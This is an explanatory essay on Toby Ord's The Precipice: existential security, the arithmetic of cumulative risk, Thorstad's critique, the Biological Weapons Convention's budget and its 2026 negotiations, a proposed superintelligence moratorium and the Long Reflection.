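# Existential Security and the Long Reflection in Toby Ord's The Precipice

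## Existential security and the catastrophes it is meant to prevent

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is about the risks that could permanently end humanity's prospects and how to escape them. Ord, a moral philosopher who wrote the book at Oxford University, had earlier worked on global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. In the book, he argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. Since the invention of nuclear weapons, people have been able to destroy their whole future, and newer technologies have added to the danger. Ord calls this period the Precipice. In a podcast interview, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *#72* (2020), he put the risk for this century at about one in six.

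Ord's plan for getting past the Precipice, his name for the current period of high existential risk, has three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. The Long Reflection follows, in which people work out what future they want before taking steps they cannot undo. Humanity sets about achieving its potential only in the third phase.

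Ord's name for the first phase, "existential security," had rarely been used before. The philosopher Will MacAskill had used it in a 2018 podcast interview, and several writers had discussed similar ideas under other names, but Ord gave the first detailed account. Shortly after the book came out, Nathan Alexander Sears used the same phrase for a different idea, a security policy framework centered on human survival.

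### Three ways to lose the future

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. He sorts these catastrophes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilization with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). All three are cases of lock-in, in which later generations cannot change some feature of the future, or can do so only with enormous difficulty. Ord deliberately excludes much that most people would call catastrophic, including a new dark age that eventually ends.

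Ord groups dystopia with extinction, even though the people in it are still alive, because he is considering what humanity could still become. A permanent global tyranny closes off good futures just as extinction does, and its subjects also suffer. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* suggests that such a world might be worse than extinction.

"Permanent" is meant loosely here. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord explains that a dystopia can be an existential catastrophe without being inescapable or lasting for millions of years, as long as entering it was the point at which humanity lost almost all its chances. This would be the case if, when the regime ends, as it eventually must, humanity is much more likely than before to slide into extinction or collapse rather than recover and flourish. A regime that leaves all the old prospects open is a dark age instead.

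Ord then divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them: nobody, a few, or most.

A dystopia that nobody wants can arise when individual and collective interests conflict. Each person may do best by using up a shared resource, whatever the others do, even though this leaves everyone poorer. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives a more extreme example from the writer Scott Alexander. In his imaginary society, everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Although every citizen hates the arrangement, none can safely be the first to stop.

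In the opposite case, most of the inhabitants welcome the world they live in. The same EA Forum entry takes its example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes a civilization that hands its affairs over to digital minds that turn out to have no conscious experience. The civilization is highly advanced, but it contains nobody for whom anything can go well or badly. Moral theories disagree about which worlds belong in this class. A classical utilitarian might include a world where everybody lives forever as the most privileged citizens of rich countries live now, because far more happiness was possible. People could enter such a dystopia gladly, which is part of the case for reflecting before committing to anything.

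The remaining type is the enforced dystopia, which a few people want and impose on everyone else. Global totalitarianism is the standard example. Ord treats Hitler's and Stalin's regimes as a proof of principle, though he finds it unclear whether either ruler aimed to control the whole world or had the means to make a regime last. Later technology may have supplied the means. He singles out artificial intelligence, which could monitor public places and online life automatically and in detail. The internet and encrypted messages also help rebels, so he claims only a "credible chance" that technology favors control overall.

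### Why a global tyranny might last

The economist Bryan Caplan had already worked out a mechanism in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter he previewed on the economics site Econlib (2005). He starts by noting that the twentieth century's totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are inherently short-lived or whether these ended early by luck, in which case future rulers could learn from their failures.

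Caplan's answer is that a totalitarian regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders are equally committed, and they lose their commitment when they see how much better people live elsewhere. The regime could seal them off from the outside world, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. It disappears if one totalitarian government rules the world, or if every government is totalitarian, since there are then no rivals to fall behind and no better life to envy. Technology could also solve the problem of succession directly. 80,000 Hours, summarising Caplan, mention longer lives for leaders, stronger surveillance and behavioural engineering, and add that reliable lie detection would let a regime keep out anyone who was not a true believer.

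The account leaves out popular resistance. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the same problem, lists it with war and failed succession among the causes that have brought down totalitarian states. Having no neighbours would not by itself free a world government from popular resistance.

Caplan also estimated a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). He openly acknowledged the guesswork involved. 80,000 Hours report this as a 5% risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, which is a stronger claim than Caplan made, and they think the perpetual version is much less likely. A tyranny could last a thousand years, fall, and leave humanity's prospects intact, so only part of Caplan's 5% would be existential catastrophe under Ord's test.

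### Low, and staying low

Existential security is a state in which the total risk of these catastrophes, over all future time, is low. Ord separates two tasks within it. *Preserving* humanity's potential means surviving the present dangers, which he compares to fighting the latest fire. *Protecting* it means building lasting safeguards, which he compares to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. People can work on both at once. Neither requires reducing the risk to zero, which Ord thinks is impossible and might do harm if people pursued it.

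Even a small risk per century accumulates, which is why it matters so much that risk "stays low". If humanity cut existential risk to 1% per century and held it there, the chance of surviving *n* centuries would be 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for a hundred centuries and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. Catastrophe would arrive after an average of 1/0.01 = 100 centuries, or ten thousand years, which is 5% of the time that *Homo sapiens* has survived.

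Now let the risk start at 1% and fall by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%

and it stays above 90% no matter how many centuries follow. The individual risks form a geometric series with the sum 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 10%, and the chance that at least one of them strikes cannot exceed their sum.

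A falling risk provides existential security only if it falls fast enough that the risks across all centuries add up to a small total. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a discussion of a risk model from the research group Rethink Priorities, includes an example of a risk that falls too slowly. One commenter assumes that the risk per century is constant but unknown, treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and lowers the estimate after each century survived. The estimated chance of extinction is then 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, and 1/4 in the third. It keeps shrinking, but the chance of surviving *n* centuries is 1/(*n* + 1), which goes to zero as *n* grows.

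The risk also does not have to keep falling if it is tiny to begin with. If some physical limit, such as the death of the last stars, would end humanity's future after a trillion years anyway, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to a total risk of about 1%. This holds only for a finite period, because over unlimited time any constant risk above zero makes catastrophe practically certain.

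Ord describes total existential risk as a non-renewable budget that humanity must divide among all its generations. If the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, the first century uses a tenth of the budget, and the first seven use just over half. A single century at Ord's present estimate of one in six would exceed that entire budget.

### What the future is worth if the risk stays high

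The philosopher David Thorstad has used this arithmetic to argue against a claim that often accompanies Ord's plan, that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value. He first made the case in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and then in *High risk, low reward* (2023), published in the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

Let every century of human existence have the value *v*, let the risk in every century be *r*, and let every catastrophe be an extinction, after which there is no more value. Humanity survives *i* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

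*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

This comes to four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, five if it is Ord's estimate of one in six, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves the risk in each later century at *r*. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything later, a total of *v*/*r*. The action is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which is never more than the value of one century of human life, however long the future could be. Halving a risk of 20% is worth the same as halving a risk of 2%, because the larger reduction in risk now is offset by the higher risk in later centuries.

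Ord can hardly reject the algebra, since Thorstad took the model from him and Thomas Adamczewski. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), Ord found that reducing existential risk has large but not overwhelming value on this simple model, and asked which further assumptions would make that value vast.

Some obvious ways to make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable add little when the risk is high. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad lets the value of successive centuries grow. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half as much as the present century under linear growth and 4.5 times as much under quadratic growth. Cutting the risk by a tenth in *every* future century, from 20% to 18%, adds only five-ninths of a century's value. These values become enormous when the risk is small, so on these models the people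 most alarmed about existential risk have the weakest case for the astronomical value of reducing it. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, a higher extinction risk also weakens a society's motive to invest in preventing extinction, because it makes the society discount the future more heavily.

A lasting fall in the risk itself restores the astronomical stakes. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils" that some civilizations pass through safely, and Ord's Precipice is the same idea. Thorstad models it as *N* centuries of high risk followed by low risk forever. The table gives his results, in multiples of *v*, for cutting this century's risk by one-tenth when the high risk is 20% per century.

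| Risk per century afterwards | *N* = 2 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 20 | *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

So the period of peril has to be short and the risk after it very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death for one weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever he does and might do better to enjoy the time he has left.

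Ord's own version of safety makes the stakes much higher than those in the table, because his risk keeps falling after the peril ends. The same one-tenth cut is worth roughly 72,000 centuries at constant value if the peril lasts two centuries, the risk then follows his schedule from 1% downward, and the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years. If the peril lasts fifty centuries instead, the cut is worth less than two centuries. Surviving the present dangers, which Ord calls "preserving", therefore has astronomical value only if "protecting" also succeeds, and soon. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) makes the related complaint that longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) often calculate with cumulative risk when they should use the risk in each period.

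### Whether the risk can fall

Ord gives several reasons to think that humanity can reduce existential risk and keep it low. He told Wiblin and colleagues that natural risk is low, since humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, which would have been almost impossible if that risk were even 1% per century. Humans therefore create nearly all of today's risk and could in principle control it. Ord adds that some kinds of work, such as improving our understanding of the risks and building institutions to manage them, reduce risk in every later century, so a constant effort could steadily lower it. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, in which case new threats would eventually stop appearing.

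Ord expects the Precipice to last only a few centuries. He argues that humanity cannot survive this level of risk for long, so it will either reduce the risk or perish. This gives us reason to think that the period will be short, but not that it will end well.

Ord relies on humanity growing wiser to reach a good outcome. He treats humanity as a single agent, much like an adolescent, that could acquire "civilizational virtues" such as patience and prudence. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), he explained that this means better collective decisions as well as wiser individuals, and gave the example of institutions for overcoming conflicts between national and common interests.

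Thorstad objects that Ord says little about why such virtues should grow or how they would reduce the risk quickly. In *High risk, low reward*, he considers two of them, patience and unity. Patience would require governments to make great sacrifices for far-future generations, and voters might well reject a government so much more patient than themselves. Unity would increase the number of people whose safety a government cares about, but two countries already hold more than 15% of the world's population each. Even a country with 5% would increase that number only twentyfold by merging with all the others, while the pessimist needs risk to fall by several orders of magnitude.

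The point about patience is a good one, but the point about unity seems too quick. Disunity not only narrows a government's concern but also produces dangers that a united world would have no reason to create. Jebari and Adler (2025) base their reply to Thorstad on these dangers in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. Great powers fight wars, and even in peacetime they race each other into reckless weapons programmes. The Soviet biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Jebari and Adler argue from theories of international relations that global institutions able to settle disputes and end this competition will probably emerge within a century or two. They concede, though, that it is hard to predict how much this would reduce risk, which is what Thorstad was asking.

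Thorstad considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner one of the best against his own position. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they move labour and research into safety, and the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the main risks come from technology more than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also depends on societies allocating their resources optimally, but safety is a global public good that each country would rather leave others to provide. Settling other planets would not help soon enough either, and it would protect mainly against natural disasters, which Ord estimates pose an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 this century.

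Thorstad's own baseline can also be challenged. In the online discussion of his working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one critic objected that it is strange to assume constant risk forever, since killing everyone should get harder as people become more numerous and spread out. Thorstad answered that in most models long survival requires risk to fall exponentially, at a fast rate and indefinitely, and that somebody has to explain what would cause this. A slower fall can be enough if the risks still add up to a small total. But somebody would still have to explain what causes it, and neither side has shown what the risk will be after the Precipice.

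Thorstad notes in a footnote that artificial intelligence might end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but he sets this possibility aside as too large for his paper. Jebari and Adler's institutions need not go that far. Their "world system of governance" could be anything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a world state with a monopoly on force. However, they estimate only extinction risk, while Ord's budget has to cover dystopia too. Caplan considers movement towards world government the great political danger because it removes the outside rivals that have helped to bring tyrannies down. In the chapter he quotes on Econlib, he warns those who want to unite the world against threats to humanity to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat."

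## Ord's international institutions and the Biological Weapons Convention budget

Ord shares Caplan's fear of a unified world, but he also thinks existing institutions cannot keep humanity safe, because they developed to deal with small and medium-sized risks. His proposals aim for enough international authority to prevent a catastrophe without creating the single power Caplan warns about.

### Managing risk without trial and error

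People usually learn to manage a danger by first suffering from it. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, Ord explained that failures are useful because investigators can work out what went wrong and because the public, having seen how bad things became, develops the will to change them. An existential catastrophe offers neither benefit, because humanity would have no later chance to apply the lessons. Governments therefore have to find the will to prevent something that has never happened before.

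Estimating the risk is also difficult. Ord told Fitch that a scientist might want a thousand trials, with at least ten occurrences, to establish a chance of about 1%. Nobody can run such trials on civilization, so risk managers have to use what he calls evidential probabilities, which are based on the best available evidence and some reasoning about what might happen. He admits that scientists are less comfortable with these. Ord also sees a danger of overreaction, since institutions that must never fail might protect people so heavily that humanity loses some of its potential without noticing.

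We can still learn from near misses and smaller disasters. One example, from Wiblin and colleagues' list of facts from the book, is that Kennedy and Khrushchev found it so hard to communicate during the Cuban Missile Crisis that they set up a direct line for written messages. COVID-19 may have been another such lesson. In *Risky Business*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative seminar report, Ord sees a "newfound willingness to act" after the pandemic. He suggests that the world start by committing 1% of global GDP to securing humanity's future, which would have been roughly $850 billion a year in 2020.

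In *The Precipice*, Ord concludes that institutions for managing existential risk need up-to-date information about the coming dangers, the ability to act decisively, and the will to do so. He adds that, for many risks, decisive action may require many or all of the world's nations to coordinate quickly.

### From minor agencies to new institutions

Ord thinks centralizing some of the international work on existential risk would have benefits, but he leaves open how far to go. The options range from incremental improvements to minor agencies, through major changes to important bodies such as the UN Security Council, to entirely new institutions for governing the most important world affairs.

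The specific recommendations in the book's appendix are mostly modest. Ord would give the World Health Organization more money and power to respond to new pandemics, and increase the International Atomic Energy Agency's capacity to check that countries keep their nuclear commitments. Each major power would appoint a senior official responsible for existential risks foreseeable within the next twenty years. More radically, he proposes investigating whether deliberately or recklessly exposing humanity to a risk of extinction could become an international crime.

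Ord was deliberately cautious. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it is very easy to create policies that do active harm, and even easier for an academic to propose something that no government could implement. He added that people who correctly diagnose a big problem often spend much less time on the remedy and promote the most obvious one.

Ord says more about the far end of the range in a later essay for the UN Development Programme, *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (2022). A body responsible for existential security would need the best available forecasting and strong trust from the public and elites of many countries. Ord suggests it might learn about trust from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which takes input from all nations and tries to report the scientific consensus neutrally and openly. The body would also have to coordinate countries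 that all want to avoid catastrophe but would bear unequal shares of the burden. Governments would have to support it strongly enough to give up some sovereignty, and keep supporting it for generations. Ord compares the task to writing a constitution for humanity, which would bind later generations but include a way for them to amend it.

Ord accepts that this support does not yet exist. The United Nations came out of the Second World War, and he expects that new global crises could quickly make stronger institutions seem inevitable. This is in tension with his case against trial and error. If governments will build the institutions only after a crisis, humanity has to hope for one that is severe enough to frighten them into acting but still survivable. The editors of the website that reposted much of the essay as *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* doubt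 that political elites, or even bodies like the climate panel, can generate the necessary trust. They think it has to grow upwards from communities.

Ord also wants institutions that represent people not yet born. He suggested to Fitch that legislatures such as the US Senate or the House of Lords could reserve seats for ombudspersons for future generations, with some way to hold them to account. Wales already has a commissioner for future generations, but Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the post has no binding power and that he did not think its holder spent any time on risks to humanity as a whole. He did not know whether such posts are a first step towards real representation or a token that lets governments feel they have dealt with the matter. Reserved seats with real votes would go further, but they would face Thorstad's objection about patience, since today's voters would have to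 agree to share power with people who cannot vote.

### World government and the bare minimum

In *The Precipice*, Ord notes that some important early thinkers about existential risk believed the danger required a form of world government. Albert Einstein, for example, campaigned for one after the Second World War. Ord says people also use the term for a politically uniform world with a single point of control, roughly the whole world as one big country. He considers this much more contentious and thinks it could increase existential risk overall, either through global totalitarianism or by permanently locking in bad values.

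The second danger can arise without a tyrant. A world government founded in 1700 by sincere and law-abiding people might have written slavery into its constitution, and there would have been no country outside it to show that a society did better without slaves.

Ord's "guess" is that humanity could better achieve existential security with the "bare minimum" of internationally binding constraints, meaning those needed to stop actors in one or two countries from jeopardizing everyone's future. Most international agreements, such as trade treaties, still work if a few countries stay outside them, but a single laboratory can cause a ban on engineered plagues to fail. Ord's constraints therefore have to bind every country, although they can cover very few activities and leave each country to govern itself in everything else.

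The minimum authority needed to meet this standard depends on how many people can cause a catastrophe and how easily others can detect them. If only a few large governments can cause one, a handful of treaties with inspections might be enough. Restraining a danger that any competent graduate student could create at home would take much more authority.

### A treaty with four employees

Existing institutions fall far short of even the bare minimum on biological weapons. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he puts the existential risk this century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and about 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. He rates engineered pandemics as the greater risk mainly because people might design a disease to kill as many people as possible.

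The main international safeguard is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. According to the Global Governance Forum (2024), it was the first multilateral treaty to prohibit an entire category of weapons. The prohibition is broad, but the treaty has no provisions for verifying compliance, and its drafters did not set up an international organization to manage it. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous bioweapons programme.

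In *The Precipice*, Ord gives the annual budget of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) as $1.4 million. Wiblin and colleagues, in a list of facts from the book, add that the convention has just four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Ord proposes to bring the BWC into line with the Chemical Weapons Convention by raising its budget to $80 million, increasing its staff to match, and giving it the power to investigate suspected breaches. The budget would grow about 57-fold, and a proportional increase in staff would bring the total to about 230 people. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the chemical treaty, has around 500.

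The BWC's budget, which Ord compares to that of a McDonald's, is small partly because the convention has so few powers. The OPCW spends much of its budget on inspectors who visit weapons stores and chemical plants. The BWC's staff mainly support meetings and help governments exchange information, and extra money alone would not let them enter a suspicious laboratory. They would need the power to investigate, which is the most important part of Ord's proposal and the hardest to obtain.

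The chemical model has limits too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice, but none did so in the treaty's first twenty-five years. Biology is also harder to inspect than chemistry. Weapons makers can use the same equipment as vaccine makers, grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample, and destroy the evidence quickly. Inspectors might still deter a large military programme, which needs buildings, staff and test sites that are hard to explain away.

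### The negotiations in 2026

Governments have tried to add verification to the BWC before. Talks on a legally binding protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and the subject stayed deadlocked until 2022, when the treaty's Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention and put verification back on the agenda. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

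The group finished its ninth session on 21 August 2026. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on BWC meetings, describes the last day in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). By the convention staff's count, 93.5% of the draft text was marked either green, meaning that the delegates had agreed on it, or yellow. The delegates had also agreed on almost all of the sub-paragraphs on verification, after the Dutch facilitator proposed a compromise that borrowed language from the treaty's prohibitions.

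Those sub-paragraphs only set out what future discussions of verification might cover, so the group could adopt all of them without giving anyone the right to inspect anything. The institutional changes closest to agreement were two mechanisms, one to advise members on science and technology and the other to promote international cooperation and assistance. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, called them a first step towards the solid institutional framework that the convention lacks.

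Many of the remaining disputes had little to do with catching violators. Delegates were still arguing over a passage about sanctions and trade restrictions, and consultations continued on a trust fund for international assistance. Iran and the United States both asked for more time on a proposal about exchanging information. The lack of money affected even the arrangements for the science mechanism. If a seat on its reporting committee falls vacant between elections, the members will meet "informally" to choose a replacement, which saves the cost of a formal meeting.

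After the August session, the group had five working days left, in December 2026, before its mandate expired. Bencini was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", and years of work might be lost. Guthrie noted that negotiators often make their final compromises only when a deadline is close, though talks have also failed because too much was left to the last few days. He found it hard to see what the next review conference, in 2027, could achieve if the group failed, since many governments would be unwilling to spend four more years on a process that might produce nothing.

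Some individual delegates were already asking whether another forum would work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the *use* of biological weapons and could provide a basis for investigating alleged attacks. This would be a poor substitute for Ord's purposes, because investigating an attack can identify the culprit and perhaps discourage the next one, but it can't prevent a catastrophe caused by the first.

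The BWC is a discouraging test of Ord's approach. Almost every government already accepts the ban, and few openly want to keep biological weapons. Yet half a century after the treaty came into force, its members were still negotiating what they could discuss about verifying compliance. Ord can reply that this shows how little effort governments have made, and that his proposal would cost about as much as the chemical treaty they already pay for. But money has not been the only obstacle. Because members decide by consensus, the least willing government has the most power over the result.

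### Inspecting laboratories and watching people

Under a stronger BWC, member governments would let outside inspectors search particular sites for weapons. Mass surveillance, by contrast, collects information about what ordinary people do, whether or not anyone suspects them. Ord calls for this kind of inspection, but he told Wiblin and colleagues that mass surveillance might help to lock in an oppressive regime.

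Ord also wants more openness about accidents in laboratories with the two highest safety ratings, BSL-3 and BSL-4. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped through a leaking pipe from a top-rated British research site at Pirbright. The authorities renewed the site's licence after repairs, and the virus escaped again two weeks later. Ord suggested to Wiblin and colleagues that scientists should handle the most dangerous diseases only at a safety level from which nothing has ever escaped. After an escape, the required level would go up.

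Ord's plan to screen orders for synthetic DNA comes closer to monitoring individuals. Customers send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. Only some companies check whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen. Ord wants all of them to check, through self-regulation if possible and international regulation if not. Screening reveals something about what a particular customer is doing, but only when that person orders DNA. The intrusion is limited, much like that of a bank checking large transfers for signs of fraud.

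These measures do not fully cover cults that might want to kill everyone. Ord worries about such groups as well as military programmes, though he considers them much less well resourced than a military. A cult does not sign treaties, and inspectors are unlikely to have its laboratory on their list. DNA screening may stop a cult that has to buy from a company, but screening protects less if people can make dangerous sequences on their own equipment. The distinction between inspection and surveillance is clear in principle, but Ord has not shown that inspection will always be enough.

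### A moratorium on superintelligence

In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord applied some of the same ideas to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. According to the summary 80,000 Hours published with the interview, he wants a moratorium on building such systems rather than a pause, because people expect development to resume automatically when a pause ends. Under a moratorium, society would first have to find a compelling case for lifting the ban.

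With this choice, the ban would stay in place if governments disagreed about whether to lift a moratorium, whereas disagreement among BWC members prevents verification and the danger remains.

Ord has not settled where to draw the line. The summary mentions a ceiling on capabilities, a limit on their annual growth, and limits on the computing power that companies may use to have AI do AI research. According to the summary, a moratorium could also backfire, because computing power might pile up while many developers wait just below the threshold, ready to race once the ban ends. Restrictions on the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment could slow that build-up, and a long ban might become easier to maintain as people got used to it and investors lost interest.

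The United States and China would have to agree first. Ord thinks they eventually could, though an early deal on AI systems that help improve AI may be harder. If progress is gradual, leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems and will want to protect their own families and countries. He also thinks racing to superintelligence to dominate the other side is a poor strategy, because a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to strike first.

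Verification is the main obstacle, as it is for biological weapons, but Ord thinks people give up on it too soon. He told Wiblin about an American and Soviet agreement to reduce the number of bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Each side could saw its bombers in half on the runway and pull the pieces apart, where the other side's spy planes would see them. Two countries could destroy AI chips like for like in the same way. Future chips might also report their location and shut down if someone blocked the signal. The summary adds physical inspections. These methods track hardware, much as arms inspectors count missiles, and don't require a government to watch its citizens. Ord also hopes that moral norms can replace some monitoring by making researchers unwilling to do the most reckless work.

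Chips may be easier to verify than germs, because advanced ones come from a handful of factories and large numbers of them need a data centre. But the bomber example has a weakness, because a spy plane could confirm that a particular bomber was in pieces but not that no others were hidden elsewhere. Ord notes that many chips are untracked and that nobody knows exactly how many have been smuggled into China. Both sides would need a reliable count of what remained before like-for-like destruction could reassure either of them.

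According to the summary, Ord also thinks that neither Silicon Valley nor the West should decide to build superintelligence before most of the world has seriously considered it, a condition that no arms treaty has imposed. He thinks building it would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity thought it desirable, because the developers would be imposing an enormous risk on strangers, and even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. A treaty between the United States and China might restrain the companies most likely to build superintelligence, but the two countries contain only about a fifth of the world's people, and no existing institution could ask the rest whether they want it built.

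## What the Long Reflection would involve

The Long Reflection is the time Ord sets aside for humanity to work out what it wants from the future, once existential security has removed the need to hurry. He wants humanity to postpone steps such as building superintelligence and spreading through the galaxy until it has a much better idea of the answer.

### Why humanity should reflect first

The idea comes from MacAskill, who founded Giving What We Can with Ord. He explained it in a January 2018 interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). The case for it starts with moral errors made by intelligent people who were trying to avoid them. Immanuel Kant was an early champion of democracy and international cooperation, yet he thought women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth. Aristotle, another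 example from the interview, was deeply committed to ethics but believed that some people could have good lives only if others were slaves (included in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection*, 2020).

People in the past were very confident in moral views that we now find appalling. MacAskill infers that we probably hold some beliefs that later generations will find just as appalling. We can't use common sense to identify them, because it contains many of the errors. He therefore recommends learning more about morality and keeping our options open in the meantime.

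Keeping options open matters because some future mistakes will be much harder to correct than past ones. A country that comes to see slavery as wrong can abolish it, but a civilization that has sent independent colonies to distant stars can't call them back. According to the essay *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming.

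MacAskill also hoped that reflection could be a shared goal for people who disagree about everything else. Even if they have different views of what civilization is for, they can agree to investigate the question before committing civilization to an answer. They would start with changes that look good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge, more empathy and better cooperation. If they never settled their differences, they could compromise by devoting part of civilization to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to pure bliss.

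### From centuries to a million years

Critics often merge several versions of the Long Reflection, although the proposed lengths differ by a factor of thousands.

| Proposer | Year | Length |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | January 2018 | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands |
| MacAskill | September 2018 | Perhaps a million years |
| Global Priorities Institute | 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years |
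| Ord | 2020 | Centuries or more |
| Ord | 2026 | Ideally thousands of years |

MacAskill offered his figure of a million years as a loose guess in a second interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018). The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre he helped set up, gave its figure in a research agenda, where it asked whether humanity would ever need a long reflection and how to carry one out.

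Ord's version in *The Precipice* is the shortest. In passages that MichaelA quotes, he guesses that centuries or more would be worthwhile and compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects in many fields lasted for generations. He would allow longer for a decision such as whether to settle other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach. Ord gave the figure of thousands of years in the online discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a July 2026 essay by the writer Wei Dai. He added, as an upper limit rather than a target, that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future.

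MacAskill defends his figures by comparing humanity to a person choosing a career. If civilization lasts a billion years, 10,000 years of thought is equivalent to about seven hours in an eighty-year life, and a million years to about a month. Neither seems excessive for a decision that will shape everything afterwards.

A longer reflection would require much more security. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, natural disasters alone would have about a 1% chance of cutting short a reflection of 10,000 years, but about a 63% chance for one of a million years.

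MacAskill and Ord also picture the participants differently. MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating what is valuable. Ord told Fitch that many people might have other projects, but anyone who wished could join a public conversation about the future.

### What people could do in the meantime

In Ord's version, humanity must be confident enough about its broad aims before each bold step that could lock in much of the future, but it does not have to finish reflecting before it acts. Life and progress in most areas would continue, and people could make changes that were minor or easy to reverse.

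Altering human biology is one of the steps that would need more thought. In his conversation with Fitch, Ord asked whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common or different groups should be free to change in different directions over centuries or millions of years. He does not assume that unity is better, but he thinks humanity may have a rare chance to make some choices together because people are now more closely connected than they have been for most of their history. Humanity might lose that chance if it divided into very different kinds of beings, which could result from redesigning human nature but not from curing a disease.

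The rule is harder to apply when change is gradual. If parents altered their children a little in each generation, their descendants could end up as different species without any parent having taken a bold or irreversible step. Ord recognises a similar gap in his definition of existential catastrophe. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity follows a bad path for millions of years but could have turned back at any time, it has failed to achieve its potential but has not suffered an existential catastrophe.

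Ord was later more specific about technology. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he wrote that humanity should delay a potentially existential technology until it is sure that the risk is low, finds a safer version, or learns that it cannot avoid the risk. It could then adopt the technologies it judged worthwhile. He complained that the economist Robin Hanson and others attack a straw man when they describe the Long Reflection as a ban on all new technology. His complaint is fair with respect to his own version, but MacAskill's early description was easier to misread because it spoke of people spending tens of thousands of years not "really trying to actually build civilization in one particular way."

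### Locking in as little as possible

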